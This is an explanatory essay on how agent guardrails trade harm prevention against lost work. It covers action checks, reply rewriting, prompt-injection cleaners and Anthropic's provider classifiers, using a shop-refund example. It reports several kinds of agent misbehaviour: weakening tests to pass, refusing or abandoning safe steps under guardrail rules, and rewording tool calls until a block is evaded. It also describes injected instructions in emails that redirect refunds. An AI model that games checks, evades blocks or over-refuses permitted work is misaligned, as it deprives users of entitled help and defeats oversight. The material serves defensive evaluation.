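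Llama Guard raised more false alarms when it read plans than when it read instructions, but it did not prevent more harm. With GPT-4o and no guardrail, an average of 47.7% of the attacks caused the intended harm. Llama Guard reduced that to 20.1% when it read instructions and 21.2% when it read plans. AgentSpec, whose false-positive rate was nearly as low as Llama Guard's on instructions, reduced it only to 35.6%.

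These results favour the instruction check partly because all the attacks altered the instruction itself. If someone instead hides a command in an email that the shop's agent reads, a check on the customer's message won't find it. The shop would need to check either the email or the action the agent takes as a result.

Checking a robot's movements one at a time can cause harm that completion rates don't measure. Wang and colleagues point out that the robot has already carried out part of its plan by the time such a check intercepts a movement. Similarly, if a guardrail stops a shop agent after it cancels an order but before it issues the refund, the customer has neither the product nor the money. The completion rate counts this as one failed task, the same as if the agent had never started.

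### The same guardrail on different tasks

The amount of useful work lost to a guardrail on one set of tasks may be a poor predictor of the amount lost on another. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge each proposed tool call from the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. They report that it cut the success rate of attacks by 77.3%, while the agent's score on legitimate tasks fell by only 2.8 points.

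Those figures average two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, in which the attacker plants instructions in the material the agent reads. The team also tested StepGuard on AgentHarm, where the harmful requests come from the user, but left that result out of the average. The harm figures are attack success rates for the first two benchmarks and a score for malicious behaviour for AgentHarm.

| Benchmark | Harm without guardrail | Harm with StepGuard | Legitimate work without guardrail | Legitimate work with StepGuard |
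|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1 | 1.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| AgentDyn | 21.2 | 9.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9 | 52.8 |

The change in legitimate work ranges from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 18.1 points on AgentHarm, about a quarter of what the unguarded agent completed there. The average loss across all three benchmarks is 7.9 points. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that AgentHarm remains a problem and that no guardrail they tested had a clearly good trade-off there. ShieldAgent, another guardrail in the comparison, reduced legitimate work by 4.4 points on AgentDojo and 52.2 on AgentHarm.

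A likely reason is that the guardrail has to assess different things in the two cases. When the attack arrives in an email, the guardrail can check whether the proposed action serves the user's request. For example, a refund to a stranger's account doesn't serve a request about a cracked kettle. When the user may be the attacker, the action always matches the request, so the guardrail has to assess the user's purpose and can easily misclassify legitimate requests that sound like misuse.

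Zheng and colleagues also came close to testing the effect of false alarms alone. They trained the guardrail in two ways that differed in how much weight training gave to safe and unsafe examples. The reweighted version wrongly flagged 21.6% of safe examples in a fixed test set, compared with 24.7% for the other. The agent's utility was higher with the reweighted version (90.7 vs. 85.3 on AgentDojo and 66.7 vs. 60.0 on AgentDyn), while attack success rose by only 0.3 points on each.

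The agent and the tasks were the same in both cases, so this is better evidence than a comparison of guardrails from different teams. However, each training method produced only one model, and another training run might give a different gap. The false-positive rates from the fixed test set also can't be used directly in the formula, which uses the share of real tasks that the guardrail stops. Those rates come from a particular collection of examples, many of which resemble attacks. With the 21.6% rate, the formula would predict a heavy loss on AgentDojo, where there was none.

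StepGuard delayed an AgentDojo task by 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the task's running time. It ran about four checks per task, and each took 0.6 seconds.

### What the agent does after a block

RoboSafe's robot recovered few of its interrupted tasks. Agents that work with software can recover more, and what they learn from a block affects how well they do. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using a guardrail model called TS-Guard. In one, a warning ended the run, and in the other, the system added TS-Guard's output to the agent's context and the agent tried again. That output includes a short analysis and judgments on whether the user's request is harmful and whether the proposed action stems from a planted instruction.

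With GPT-4o as the agent and attacks planted in AgentDojo's tasks, the agent completed 26.9% of users' tasks without a guardrail, 20.8% when guardrail warnings ended the run, and 42.8% when the agent received the warnings as feedback. Attacks succeeded 56.2% of the time without a guardrail and about 1% of the time with either guardrail setup. With a smaller agent, Qwen2.5-14B, the completion rates were 42.6%, 36.5% and 42.7% respectively, so feedback avoided the loss from ending runs but barely improved on having no guardrail.

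A guardrail can raise completion here because attacks stop useful work. An agent that follows an instruction hidden in an email may never get back to the customer's refund, and a warning can return it to the task. The gain depends on how often attacks happen, so a business that is rarely attacked probably won't see its completion rate rise by 16 points.

The comparison between ending the run and giving feedback doesn't isolate that one difference either. The setup that ended runs also had a separate filter on incoming text, and that filter's errors may account for some of the 22-point gap. On another benchmark, ASB, with instructions planted in tool results, the gap for GPT-4o was only 2.4 points.

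Mou and colleagues isolated the effect of the feedback's content. On those ASB tasks, the smaller agent completed 52.3% without a guardrail, 52.5% when the feedback was only a safety rating, and 58.1% with TS-Guard's full output. Attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time with the full output, compared with 26.0% with the rating alone. An agent told only that a call was "unsafe" has to guess what to change, but if it is told that the account number came from a planted email, it can use the customer's own account.

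Good feedback to the agent doesn't make up for a guardrail that misjudges its actions. When ShieldAgent replaced TS-Guard in the same feedback procedure, GPT-4o completed 24.9% of the AgentDojo tasks, slightly fewer than without a guardrail. Mou and colleagues' accuracy figures for calls taken from AgentDojo imply that ShieldAgent wrongly flagged 54% of the safe calls, compared with 7% for TS-Guard. An agent that gets warnings about roughly half of its correct calls will often abandon the right approach.

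Agents also abandon work that nobody objected to. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) drew 15 rules from records of coding agents' past failures and loaded the relevant ones into the context of the coding agent Claude Code before it acted. Under a typical rule, the agent should fix the source code rather than weaken a failing test to make it pass, unless the task asks it to weaken the test. AgentGuard doesn't intercept calls, so it isn't an action check in the strict sense, but it is useful evidence because the rules include a safe alternative and three reviewers read all the runs to see what work was lost.

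Each of the 100 test tasks combined legitimate steps with one designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share of runs in which the agent handled the bad step properly, did nothing abnormal and finished all the legitimate work rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

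But in 55 of the 300 guarded runs, the rules prevented some legitimate work. In 29 of those, they also prevented something abnormal. The agent usually failed by refusing, skipping or abandoning steps that were still safe and possible. It did this in 58 guarded runs and in none of the unguarded ones. It is as if the kettle customer had also asked for a discount she wasn't entitled to, and the agent refused both the discount and the refund.

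The share of runs that finished all the legitimate steps fell from 49.0% to 42.0% with the rules. Dai and Wang say this is no evidence of a systematic reduction, because the difference isn't statistically significant. But the 95% interval extends from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 17, so the test can't rule out a large loss, just as Verma and colleagues' test can't rule out a small one. Reviewers who read the runs found a cause that the average didn't show, though they could tell which runs had the rules, which may have influenced their judgments. Every task also contained a troublesome step, so the figure of 55 in 300 doesn't apply to ordinary work.

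Blocking an agent's actions can also help it get more work done. In *EVIACT*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that repairs software bugs and compared enforcing a set of checks with only reporting their results. The checks narrow the search to a few pieces of code and reject any patch that doesn't compile or that fails the tests for the reported bug. When a patch fails, the agent gets the compiler or test output. After repeated failures, it looks for the bug elsewhere.

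On 300 bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, the agent solved 68.3% without the checks, 72.7% when it received their results as advice, and 81.0% when the checks were binding. Making the checks binding rather than advisory thus added 8.3 points (95% interval 5.7 to 11.1). Binding checks also cost less, at 1 cent per bug compared with 3.4 cents, presumably because the agent spent less effort on patches that could not work.

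These checks concern quality, not safety. Rejecting a patch that doesn't compile loses no useful work, because the patch can't fix the bug. The test check is more fallible, since a language model writes the tests for these bugs from the bug report, but its result still depends on running the code. Few safety checks have this advantage. A guardrail that judges whether a customer deserves a refund can't settle the question by running code. The closest equivalent for the shop is a rule that looks up the order and rejects a refund larger than the price paid. Like the guardrail that Naik and colleagues tested, such a rule mostly catches the agent's own mistakes.

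### What makes an action check cheap

The formula for blocks that end a task extends to agents that can recover. Let q be the share of legitimate tasks that need an action the guardrail considers risky, e the share of those that it wrongly stops, and r the share of stopped tasks that the agent rescues. Then

loss in completion ≈ c × q × e × (1 − r)

The product q × e is f, the false-positive rate per task used earlier, and with no recovery this formula gives the same result as the earlier one. The formula assumes that stopped tasks are as likely to succeed as others. It also leaves out tasks that the guardrail saves by catching a mistake or an attack, so the real change in completion can be better than the formula gives.

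Suppose the shop's agent completes 70% of its tasks, and 10% of tasks need a risky action. The guardrail wrongly blocks 10% of those, and the agent recovers from half of the blocks. The completion rate falls by 0.35 percentage points, or between three and four tasks per 1,000, which almost no test would detect. If 80% of tasks need a risky command, as with an agent for system administrators, and the other figures are unchanged, the rate falls by 2.8 points, or by 5.6 without recovery.

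Verma and colleagues report completion as an average over five domains, which can mislead because the domains involve different kinds of work. Without a guardrail, unsafe executions were most common in file and database work and in system administration, at 21.5% each. Checks and plan revision reduced the rate in system administration only to 16.5%, and Verma and colleagues recommend human approval for high-risk tools in that domain. If legitimate system administration also suffered most from false alarms, averaging it with the other four domains would have hidden much of the loss.

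Whether the agent can recover depends on why the guardrail blocked the call. If the order number was mistyped, the agent can correct it. But if the guardrail wrongly classifies the customer as not owed anything, a reworded call should be blocked too, because the facts haven't changed. An agent that rewords its calls until one passes will get around correct blocks as easily as mistaken ones. The safe way to recover is to provide new evidence, such as a photo of a cracked kettle, or to ask a member of staff.

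A high recovery rate is therefore good only if the agent doesn't also get around justified blocks. Verma and colleagues checked for this and found that none of their 31 plan revisions led to a different unsafe call. That is encouraging, but with so few revisions the true rate could still be as high as about 9% (one-sided 95% confidence limit).

The shop can estimate q before it installs the guardrail by counting how many past legitimate tasks used an action that the guardrail would classify as risky. If every refund counts as risky, most of the agent's useful tasks will include a risky action. If only refunds to a new card count, it may be one task in fifty, and even an inaccurate check would then block few legitimate tasks. But a fraudulent refund to the original card would go through unchecked.

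## Rewriting replies that fail a check: what is gained and what is lost

A check on the agent's reply comes after the work is done. The shop's agent has already refunded the 40 euros, and only its message to the customer is faulty. If the guardrail withholds the message, she hears nothing, so trying to repair the message makes sense.

### Evaluate, rewrite, evaluate again

Suppose the agent writes that the courier broke the kettle and that the refund will arrive tomorrow. The refund is real, but the order record contains nothing about a courier's mistake or a payment date.

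RAIL Guard, Verma and colleagues' system, has a model rewrite a failing reply until a version passes or the attempts run out. An evaluator scores each version from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions: fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact, which covers how helpful the reply is. In its more thorough mode, the evaluator is a language model that also explains each score and suggests improvements. If the overall score is below a threshold, the rewriting model receives this feedback and writes a new version.

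Self-repair, in which the original model rewrites its own reply, and server-side rewriting both follow these steps. The server uses a safety-tuned model instructed to satisfy all eight dimensions. Block-and-retry is simpler. It discards the reply and asks the original model again without telling it what was wrong.

Any such loop needs a rule for replies that never pass. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop that sends a fixed refusal if the last attempt fails. The shop could instead pass the message to a member of staff.

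### What happened to 426 failing replies

Verma and colleagues gave four models 1,200 prompts about healthcare, finance, law, education, customer support and programming, and evaluated 4,276 replies. Of these, 426 (10.0%) scored below the threshold of 7.0. The researchers tried each of the three methods on all 426, with up to three attempts per reply.

They report convergence, the share of replies that reached the threshold, both for all eight dimensions and for only five. The second figure leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, which between 82% and 93% of all replies failed and which the researchers believe rewriting cannot fix.

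| | Original replies | Block-and-retry | Server-side rewriting | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence, eight dimensions | none | 49.1% | 96.9% | 60.3% |
| Convergence, five fixable dimensions | not given | 79.8% | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Utility score (1 to 5) | 4.70 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.78 |
| Similarity to the original | 1 | not given | 0.758 | 0.872 |

Server-side rewriting got nearly every reply past the evaluator, but the average utility score fell by 1.05 points, or 22.3%. The rewrites also moved further from the original meaning, as measured by cosine similarity. Some replies did much worse than the average, and a plot of individual replies shows many server-side rewrites with scores between 1 and 3.

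GPT-5.2, the judge, had already given the original replies 4.70 out of 5, so they had little room to improve. Only 0.9% of all 4,276 replies, or about 38, failed on safety, so at least nine in ten of the 426 must have failed on something else. For most of them, rewriting traded usefulness for better scores on qualities like reliability rather than for protection from harm.

The result also comes mostly from programming, with 175 of the 426 replies, and law, with 129. Only 22 replies come from customer support. Block-and-retry and self-repair each fixed 21 of those 22, and server-side rewriting fixed all of them. With so few cases, the true rates could be much lower, but the shop should probably try the two cheaper methods before it pays for a separate rewriter.

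The paper's abstract states that self-repair caused "no significant utility loss (p=0.177)". That p-value compares self-repair, which scored 4.78, with block-and-retry, which scored 4.74. The paper reports no test of self-repair against the original replies. The claim is probably still right. If the p-value comes from an ordinary test of averages, the 95% interval for the 0.04 difference runs from about −0.02 to +0.10. A comparison with the original replies is likely to be about as precise, and self-repair scored 0.08 higher than they did.

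A bigger problem is that the utility averages include replies that never passed. Self-repair left 169 of the 426 below the threshold, and the average counts them as if the customer had received them, though a shop that enforces the threshold would withhold them. The table below gives each withheld reply the lowest grade, 1, and assumes the replies that passed are as useful as the published average.

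| Method | Utility if all eight dimensions count | Utility if only the five fixable ones count |
|---|---|---|
| Block-and-retry | 2.84 | 3.98 |
| Server-side rewriting | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Self-repair | 3.28 | 4.27 |

Server-side rewriting is the best method under the stricter rule and the worst under the looser one. A customer who wants her 40 euros back probably doesn't need a refund message that cites its sources or reflects diverse perspectives, so the shop has good reason to choose the looser rule and therefore to use self-repair.

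### Why the server's versions were less useful

A separate rewriter might make replies less useful because it lacks context, is a weaker model, or writes to satisfy the evaluator. Verma and colleagues didn't test these causes separately, and their two closed loops differ in both the model and its instructions. The comparison does show that feedback alone isn't enough to cause the loss, since replies stayed useful under self-repair, which also used feedback.

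The judge, GPT-5.2, may account for part of the drop, since it might prefer replies from itself and related models. Based on the failure rates, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 wrote roughly 230 of the 426 original replies. Even if the judge scored each of those a full point too high, that would explain only about half of the 1.05-point drop.

Missing context can't have mattered much to the rewriter in this experiment, because the prompts came with only a one-line system prompt and no tools. But if a shop's rewriter can't see the order record, it can't tell whether a refund will arrive "tomorrow", so the safest repair is to say vaguely that it will arrive in due course.

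Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, studied how much agents' replies depend on what only the agent has seen. Eight models worked on research and business projects for a scripted client, and 54% of their 480 replies were unusable. Most of these referred to material the client had never seen or used labels the agent had invented during its work. After three or more turns of tool use, 70% of replies were unusable. A rewriter needs access to the agent's work to replace an invented label with its meaning.

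Yet a separate rewriter made these replies better. When Jiang and colleagues put explicit requirements for the reply in the agent's own context, the share of unusable replies fell from 52% to 43%. When a second model rewrote the replies under the same requirements, the share fell from 52% to 36%, and human annotators who didn't know which version they were reading confirmed the improvement. The exact rates are rough because they come from a model playing the client, whose ratings agree only moderately with people's (a kappa of 0.60). But they show that rewriting by another model doesn't have to make a reply less useful, at least when the rewriter is told to improve usefulness.

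There is also some evidence that weaker models produce less helpful rewrites. Bei and colleagues had several models rewrite unsafe replies. Two outside judges, o3 and GPT-5.2, then graded the helpfulness of each rewrite from 1 to 4, based on how well it served the legitimate part of the user's request.

| Rewriter | Safety | Information kept | Helpfulness | Good on all counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
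| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 2.59 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.92 | 3.67 | 2.46 | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by PolicyMem | 3.98 | 3.50 | 2.84 | 76.8% |

"Untrained" models had no special training for rewriting, and the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The larger Qwen3 model was clearly more helpful than the smaller one. But after training, the smallest model was almost as helpful as the largest and much safer, so a team need not rule out a small rewriter.

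In the same study, PolicyMem's own assessor judged 99.1% of flagged replies safe after one rewrite, while outside judges considered only 76.8% of rewrites good on all counts, though the two figures come from slightly different tests. The outside judges also rated the rewrites highly for safety, at 3.98 out of 4. But the assessor doesn't measure helpfulness, so a loop that stops once it passes a reply can leave that reply safe but unhelpful.

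RAIL Guard's evaluator includes helpfulness in its user impact score, which makes its result harder to explain. Verma and colleagues report that scores on all five fixable dimensions, including user impact, rose under every method. The evaluator therefore rated the server's versions as more helpful than the originals, while GPT-5.2 rated them as much less helpful. The server's rewriter may have learned from the feedback how to score well with that evaluator, or GPT-5.2 may have scored its replies too low. Finding out would require people to grade the replies, which nobody has done.

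### From the loss per reply to the loss over all traffic

The 22.3% applies only to replies that failed the check. The definition of utility loss that Kuamr and colleagues use averages over everything the model writes, so it includes the replies that the guardrail left alone. The conversion is simple:

loss over all traffic = share of replies rewritten × loss per rewritten reply

In this experiment that is 10.0% × 22.3%, or about 2.2%. This assumes that the guardrail leaves passing replies unchanged and that they are as useful as the failing ones were before rewriting.

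Both numbers matter to the shop, because the 2.2% covers its service as a whole and the 22.3% covers only the customers who get rewritten replies. A small average can hide a group of customers who consistently get poor answers, for example because their problems involve legal terms that lower the evaluator's score.

The share of replies rewritten can vary a lot with the kind of work. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 46.1% of programming replies failed the check, compared with 0.5% of customer support replies. If each rewrite causes a 22.3% loss, the overall loss is about 10% for a programming assistant and 0.1% for a support agent using the same model and guardrail. With all four models, replies to borderline prompts failed more often than replies to adversarial ones.

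The threshold has at least as much influence on the overall loss. The median reply scored 7.5, half a point above the threshold, so raising the threshold to 7.5 would send about half of all replies to the rewriter. At the same loss per rewrite, the loss over all traffic would rise from 2.2% to about 11%. Before switching the rewriter on, a deployer can estimate the share of replies it would rewrite by running the evaluator on a few hundred past replies and counting how many fall below each possible threshold.

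### Is rewriting text really costlier than checking actions?

Verma and colleagues conclude that rewriting involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness, while checks on an agent's actions do not. Their two experiments can't establish this because they tested different interventions and measured different outcomes. The rewriting experiment measured the usefulness of the rewritten replies, as graded by GPT-5.2. The experiment on action checks measured task completion, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided that a task was complete.

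The experiments also average over different populations, which largely explains the contrast between 22.3% and zero. The usefulness score covers only replies that failed a check. The completion rate covers all legitimate tasks, and the action check did not interfere with about 98% of those. Averaged over all replies, as above, the loss from rewriting is 2.2%. The action check wrongly stopped a similar share of legitimate tasks, though that figure measures interruptions rather than lost usefulness.

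A wrongful block can be worse for a single customer than a rewrite. A blocked refund may leave her with nothing, while a rewritten reply keeps, on average, more than three-quarters of its score. The text-only check in the agent experiment, which blocked calls instead of rewriting replies, also did not reduce completions.

In self-repair, 21 replies got worse, which the researchers report as a regression rate of 12.4%. In the agent experiment, none of 31 revised plans led to a different unsafe action, so the researchers suggest that revising plans is safer than rewriting content. But the 12.4% is a share of only the 169 replies that self-repair failed to fix. The 21 replies make up 4.9% of all 426 that went through self-repair.

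If the true rate were 4.9%, the chance of seeing no failures in 31 attempts would still be about 21%, so the data don't show a reliable difference. The two counts also measure different things. A reply that gets worse may only be less clear, while a revised plan counts as a failure only if the agent switches to another unsafe action. Neither count is evidence about server-side rewriting, since all 21 regressions came from self-repair.

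### Removing errors by removing the answer

If a guardrail scores replies only by their errors, an empty reply gets a perfect score. In *Phantom Merge*, Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026) found a rewriter that came close to this. They study agents that choose one item but describe it with facts about another, or with properties the user only asked for. For example, a shop's agent might recommend a steel kettle but promise the two-year guarantee that comes with the glass one.

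Their shopping test has 243 runs with 274 claims about the chosen product, of which 156 were wrong and 118 were right. The researchers compared several ways of correcting the claims. RARR, an existing method that they adapted, checks claims against the evidence and revises them. Their own method, Fixed-Anchor Correction, first estimates from the model's internal state which claims are risky. It then replaces a wrong value with the one recorded for the chosen product, or deletes the claim if it finds no replacement. It leaves the other claims unchanged.

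| Method | Runs that still contain an error | Claims left, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.4% | 100% |
| RARR on every claim | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| RARR on flagged claims only | 5.3% | 37.0% |
| Deleting flagged claims | 5.3% | 35.8% |
| Fixed-Anchor Correction, same flagged claims | 5.3% | 59.3% |
| Fixed-Anchor Correction, complete system | 6.2% | 80.7% |

RARR removed every measured error but left only about 11 claims. Since 118 of the original claims were correct, it must have removed or altered at least 107 correct ones. When the researchers gave RARR only the flagged claims, nine times as many claims remained, so much of the damage came from letting it work on the whole reply.

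Fixed-Anchor Correction kept far more, and when the methods were given the same flagged claims, it left no more runs with errors than RARR or deletion. The shares in the last column count all claims in the final reply, including new ones, so 80.7% is not the share of correct claims that survived. People checked the 57 claims that the method rewrote in the test with the same flagged claims, and the evidence supported all of them. The error rates are less certain, because Zhu and colleagues measured them mainly with their own detector.

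The advantage disappears when there is nothing to replace an error with. In a set of telecom tasks, 52.4% of runs contained an error at the start. Fixed-Anchor Correction reduced that only to 47.6%. Deleting the flagged claims reduced it to 1.6%, but also removed about half of all claims. If the shop has no record of when the customer's money will arrive, the guardrail should delete "tomorrow" and leave the rest of the message unchanged.

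### Changing only what is wrong

Other systems also limit how much they change. The corrector in *Stream Aligner* (2025) goes through a reply one sentence at a time, copying acceptable sentences and rewriting the others. In the kettle message, it would keep the refund confirmation and change only the sentence about the courier.

*RISA* (2026) describes a system that intervenes only when a model wrongly refuses a request or answers one it should have refused. Replacing a harmful answer with a refusal is easy, but turning a needless refusal into a good answer is harder. The original model has to write the new answer, and the guardrail can't supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks.

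A corrector can even make replies more useful if the originals leave room for improvement. *Aligner* (2024) reports that a trained corrector with 7 billion parameters improved helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% across the models it corrected. Helpfulness improved most for models that tended to avoid risky answers. This result doesn't contradict the loss that Verma and colleagues found, because replies that already score 4.70 out of 5 leave little room for improvement.

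A guardrail can also edit what the agent reads. Some systems remove embedded instructions from tool results before the agent reads them. If this works, the system removes a command planted in a customer's email, and the agent can still process the customer's refund.

It can also remove something the agent needs. *PISanitizer* (2025) tested its cleaning method on AgentDojo, the benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. Without attacks, cleaning lowered the agent's completion rate from 82% to 71%. Of the 13 cases where cleaning had affected the result, 11 contained legitimate instructions that the task depended on. Under attack, cleaning raised the completion rate from 40% to 67% and reduced the share of successful attacks from 48% to 3%.

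By those figures, cleaning lowers task completion by 11 points when there is no attack and raises it by 27 points when there is one. More tasks get completed overall if attackers reach more than about 29% of them (11 divided by 38), but few shops are attacked that often. A shop might still want cleaning because one successful attack can do more harm than many failed tasks, but it should expect to lose some useful work.

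A more selective cleaner lost less useful work. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to mark each word or part of a word that belongs to an instruction for an AI system, and the guardrail deletes the marked text. Instructions for human readers stay, so an email that asks the customer to post the kettle back would reach the agent intact. The table shows the share of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that agents completed when there was no attack. The results for the cleaner are from the version also trained on examples of attacks.

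| Agent | No guardrail | Detector that blocks | CommandSans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 7.2% | 77.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 88.7% | 8.3% | 84.5% |

Both guardrails scanned the same tool results, but agents could do most of their work with the one that cleaned the text and almost none with the detector that stopped the agent. By the formula for blocks that end a task, the detector must have stopped about nine legitimate tasks in ten. The guardrails used different models for detection, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning instead of blocking. It does show that a false alarm prevents much less useful work when the guardrail deletes a few words than when it stops the agent.

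Das and colleagues report no significant loss in useful work, but 97 tasks are too few to rule one out. Claude completed four fewer tasks with the cleaner. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 5. GPT-4o completed eight more tasks, but that gain is just as uncertain, and I see no obvious reason why cleaning harmless text should help. The evidence for protection is clearer, since the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o fell from 34.7% to 3.5%.

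The shop can avoid some of the damage by choosing which text to clean. Strangers write the emails, reviews and web pages that its agent reads, and these rarely need to contain commands for an AI system. But the refund policy may consist largely of such commands, for example an instruction to refund items under 50 euros without asking for a return. If the cleaner removed them, the agent would lose the rules it is supposed to follow. The policy should therefore bypass the cleaner, but this is safe only as long as customers and other outsiders can't edit the policy.

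## Blocking and model switching by the provider

The shop can exempt its refund policy from a cleaner it runs itself, but not from the classifiers its model provider runs on the same traffic. Most of the evidence about these classifiers comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic has documented its classifiers and loosened some of them in 2026 after complaints about false alarms.

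### How a classifier stops an answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design. A team at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should permit and block. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated example conversations for each entry, and the team trained two classifiers on them. One judges the user's message. The other follows the reply as it is generated and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

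When a classifier checks an answer as it is being written, the user can start reading at once, but a long answer gives the classifier many chances to raise a false alarm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced this problem by averaging scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word has less effect. They also reduced the computation needed by splitting the system into two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system then uses a weighted average of both scores to make its decision. If only the probe raises a false alarm, the answer usually gets an extra check instead of being blocked.

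Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, also has a probe and a second check for cybersecurity, according to the education company DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. OpenAI has also used two stages. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage checks for a sensitive topic, such as biology, while their own first stage checks for attempts to get around the safeguards.

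### What follows a flag

Anthropic's support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* also covers the later Opus 5.5. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected services, so a user can lose an answer because of text she didn't write. Suppose the cracked kettle is a Wi-Fi model, and the customer, unsure whether to accept a replacement, attaches an article about hackers breaking into such kettles. If the article contains the attack code, a cybersecurity classifier might flag her refund request.

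What happens next depends on the topic and the model. The table combines that page with Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which covers the company's more capable Fable models. "Dual-use" requests could serve either research or an attack.

| Flagged topic | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
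| Dual-use biology | No fallback, safeguards like those of Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Building frontier language models | No fallback | Opus 5 answers | An Opus model answers |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | An Opus model may answer |

Anthropic's own apps switch to a weaker model automatically and notify the user. The conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. Switching back may not work, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses until they edit the message or pick a weaker model.

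The shop's agent calls the model through an API, the interface for other companies' software, instead of through those apps. In the API, fallback is off until the developer configures it. Without fallback, a flagged request returns a status code of 200, which normally means success, and a separate field gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. Software that checks only the status code would treat the refusal as a finished answer.

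### What this does to a long agent task

Suppose the agent has searched the refund policy, looked up order 4417 and cancelled the replacement. It then opens the customer's attachment, and the classifier flags it.

Without fallback, the run ends at the refusal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that trying again doesn't help, because the refused material is still in the history and the same model will refuse again. The customer has no replacement or refund, and the shop has paid for the earlier steps.

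A stop in mid-answer is harder to handle. If the classifier stops the model while it is writing the refund call, the call is incomplete and the shop's software can't parse it. The refund doesn't go through, but the developer has to remove the fragment before another model can continue. If the model was writing to the customer, she may already have read part of the message.

With fallback, the weaker model takes over, and later turns go straight to it. When an agent delegates parts of a task to subagents, only the agent that triggered the flag changes model, so one report may combine work from two models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes how Anthropic's coding tool recorded switches in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

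Fallback can also fail in ways a quick test would miss. Bricken and colleagues warn that each request needs its own fallback setting, and that the code for retry buttons and tool-use continuations often builds its own requests and omits the setting. If the fallback model is overloaded, the request stays refused. When they wrote the guide in June, automatic fallback was unavailable through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, so customers there had to retry from their own software.

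Anthropic has also changed its billing for blocked requests. In June, it didn't charge for a request that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. By September, it did charge if the block came from its classifiers for biology, frontier development or distillation (extracting a model's capabilities to train a competitor). Anthropic says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that false positives are rarest in these categories, but a biologist still pays when one of these classifiers blocks a harmless question.

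### Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company restricted to a small group that included cyberdefenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 would hand higher-risk requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, said that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8 and that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

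According to Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, the technical document published with Fable 5 described a safeguard that would make the model less effective on requests aimed at building frontier language models, without notifying the user. A user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had failed or the safeguard had limited it, and nobody outside the company could count the false alarms.

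After an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible when it switched flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

Anthropic then temporarily suspended access to both models. When Fable 5 returned, programmers complained. *False Positives*, an article on the news site it-daily, describes problems with projects in C, C++ and Rust, which are languages for low-level software. Words such as "unsafe" or "hook" in a project could trigger a block or a switch to another model, although "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust. In some documented cases, even a request to find unused lines of code triggered a switch from Fable 5 to Opus.

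The largest correction came in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company had launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

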